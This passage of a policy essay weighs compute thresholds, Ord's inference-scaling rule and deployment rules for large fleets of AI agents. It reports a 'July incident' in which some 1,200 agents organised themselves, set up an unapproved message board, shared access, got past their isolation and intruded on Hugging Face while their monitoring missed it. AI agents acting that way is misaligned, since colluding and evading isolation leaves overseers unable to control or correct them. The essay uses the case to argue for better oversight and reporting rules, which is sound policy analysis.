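In the July incident, ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, and no combination of those scores would have shown that 1,200 agents had organised themselves. Deactivating the research model did not fully solve the problem, because agents on a different model had already built on the group's messages.

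A test for groups would have to run many copies together for days, let them communicate, and score what the whole group did. Such a test would be expensive, and good behavior in a group of 100 is weak evidence about a group of 10,000. It would still be more informative than a few dozen more attempts by one agent.

### Ord's argument about inference scaling

A company can also get round a training-compute line without running a fleet, by letting its model use much more inference on each task, as reasoning models do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that if progress came mainly from such scaling, training compute would stop being a reliable sign of danger. He gives a rule of thumb for how powerful a model becomes, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and pre-training is the main training run:

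effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. If each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model far above California's.

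By the same rule, the model in the example above would need about 2.7 times the usual inference compute to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and about 72 times to match one trained with 10^26. The 0.7 in the rule is a rough average. The studies Ord relies on, one of which used board games, give values between 0.5 and 1, so the 72 could be between 20 and 400.

The rule breaks down at extremes. It would put all 100,000 copies working on one task level with a model that took more than 10^28 FLOP to train, which is implausible given how little extra copies added in the Ringelmann study. Ord acknowledged that many methods of using more inference reach a plateau beyond which extra compute doesn't help. But he thought developers were raising these plateaus quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

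*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if inference substitutes for training compute, each further gain needs a multiple of the previous amount, as in training. This limits how far a weak model can go, but it doesn't make a fixed threshold reliable, because a factor of 72 is well within what developers have used.

Ord himself gives a better reply, which is that the extra inference is expensive. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Open-weight models also become less dangerous, because whoever downloads one has to pay for all that inference. An operator therefore has to choose between running many copies on separate tasks and using much more inference on a few. The fleet of 100,000 could work at the 10^26 level on about 1,400 tasks at once. That would be a poor trade for most businesses, but it might be enough for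 someone who needs only a few difficult successes.

According to Ansari's summary, defenders of compute thresholds see them as a first filter, which governments should combine with capability tests and monitoring after release. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, and a threshold based on it exempts most developers. The most detailed defence of the EU's threshold that he found acknowledges that enforcement at the inference stage is an open problem. I think they are right that the filter is useful, but it offers no protection against a fleet built from models it has already let through.

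One possible fix is to add deployment compute to the total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure meant to reflect performance should include inference. Ord sees a serious difficulty, because the current rules separate dangerous models from harmless ones, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone was using the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't know that when it publishes the weights.

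Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The lower threshold would cover the model in the example if it were a reasoning model. It would probably miss a population that made many separate attempts and kept the one that passed a test, since ordinary models can do that without special training. Ord concedes that his proposal would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

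### Are rules for frontier companies enough?

Someone could accept all this and still think that governments are right to focus on the strongest models. At any given time, a few companies own those models, and the companies' own defenders and their governments can use them before anyone else. A large group of weaker agents would face better models running on more chips. Most large fleets of agents also run inside companies that the laws already cover. On this view, a rule for every user of small models would cost a lot and distract regulators from the systems that could do the most harm.

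The first half of this is plausible for cybersecurity. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, defenders have that long to find and fix the flaws that weaker models will later be able to find. But GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from published fixes that had not yet reached users, so finding the flaws first was not enough. A stronger model does not shorten the delay between publishing a fix and installing it unless the people responsible for every machine install updates faster.

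Making many attempts also helps an attacker who needs only one success. Suppose better defences cut the chance that an attempt works from 1% to 0.1%. An operator that makes 500 attempts, each on a different company, then has a 39% chance of getting in somewhere, down from 99%. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is back to 99%. If the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 5,000 attempts will cost in 20 months what 500 cost now. The defenders' costs fall too, and they will have better models by then, so the attacker may never catch up with a well-run bank, but it could catch up with a small hospital that runs old software.

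Defenders are in a much better position when a task needs many dependent steps or good judgment, because adding more weak agents helps least on such tasks. The evidence so far also fits Cotra's view that the frontier systems at any given time can do the worst damage. The July group ran on strong models, and no population of clearly weak agents has done anything comparable.

The claim that covered companies run most large fleets is only partly true. The 1,200 agents were OpenAI's, and the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler were Anthropic's. But the largest fleet to write one program, with about 2,000 agents, belonged to Cursor, which was using OpenAI's model. OpenAI could have cut off Cursor's access, but not if the agents had run an open-weight model on rented machines.

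Coverage also provides limited protection. California's law mainly makes companies publish plans, assess risks and report incidents, and OpenAI's own safeguards failed in July. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models, like the one that led the attack. Ord thought the Act required oversight only once a company deployed a model in the EU. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the Act also applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what that means for inference.

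These laws may cover more weak models over time. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be well behind the frontier. However, better training methods and distillation let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which can keep models below the threshold. Either way, the only real opportunity to apply a law to the developer of an open-weight model is before release. A developer that had to assess what 100,000 copies could do, and not just one, might decide to keep some weights private.

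The rules for frontier companies probably cover the worst danger at any given moment. They leave out operators who run large fleets of agents on a cheap model that is a few months old and can't be recalled. A rule that covers those operators has to apply to deployment.

### Rules for deployment

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict inference. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. His ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill. He judged none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs its own models. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, although controls on the platform around it can survive. Ansari made the ratings alone, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. That is reasonable agreement for a first survey, but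 it doesn't prove that the tools would work.

The most developed proposal is to make cloud companies check their customers, as banks do. They could also keep records and cut off customers who break the rules. Supporters first had large training runs in mind, where one identifiable customer commits to a huge job for months. Ansari points out that inference arrives as a stream of small requests, many of them from other programs. Reading those requests to learn their purpose would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording who trained a model.

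Checks on who is renting the machines avoid part of this problem, because the cloud company would not need to read anything. But a customer can easily evade them by splitting its order. If the operator of the 100,000 copies rented its 4,000 chips from 40 companies, each would see a customer with 100 chips. The companies or a regulator would have to compare records to notice, and a front company in each country would make even that difficult. The checks also do not cover people who run small models on their own computers.

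Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in their controlled market to carry an identifier tied to its owner. A law could require the same wherever agents open accounts, spend money or rent servers. Identifiers would have helped on Moltbook, where outsiders could not tell how few owners the agents had. They would reveal a fleet only if they showed that two agents have the same owner, which raises privacy objections.

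An agent that nobody controls would not carry an honest identifier. The requirement would still have some value if banks and cloud companies refused to deal with agents that had none, because rogue agents would then have to steal or borrow identities. The July agents shared access freely among themselves, so investigators could not assume that the named owner's agent was the one using its identifier.

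Governments could also require the operators of large fleets to register them, name the models involved and show that they can stop every copy. A limit on the number of agents would be easy to evade, because an operator can give one agent the work of ten. Inference compute is harder to disguise. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP a year, an operator would have to register once it kept about 1,300 H100-equivalents busy all year. About 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, so there could be at most about 12,000 operators of that size. Most would be harmless, such as companies that recommend videos, but a regulator could handle that many registrations.

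This rule would catch the fleet in the example but would have missed the July group. If 1,200 agents each produced 50 tokens a second for five days with the same compute per token, they would have used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the threshold. Rereading their own histories would add too little to matter. A fleet's size is a measure of how much work it can do, but a poor guide to whether a small part of it has started to pursue something else.

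A regulator needs reports of how agents behave, whatever model they run on. It could ask operators to report when agents communicate through unapproved channels, get past their isolation, or gain access to machines outside their task. OpenAI's staff saw an improvised message board on 27 June and let the test continue. Under California's current 15-day deadline, a report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the intrusion on Hugging Face began, so the deadline would have to be shorter.
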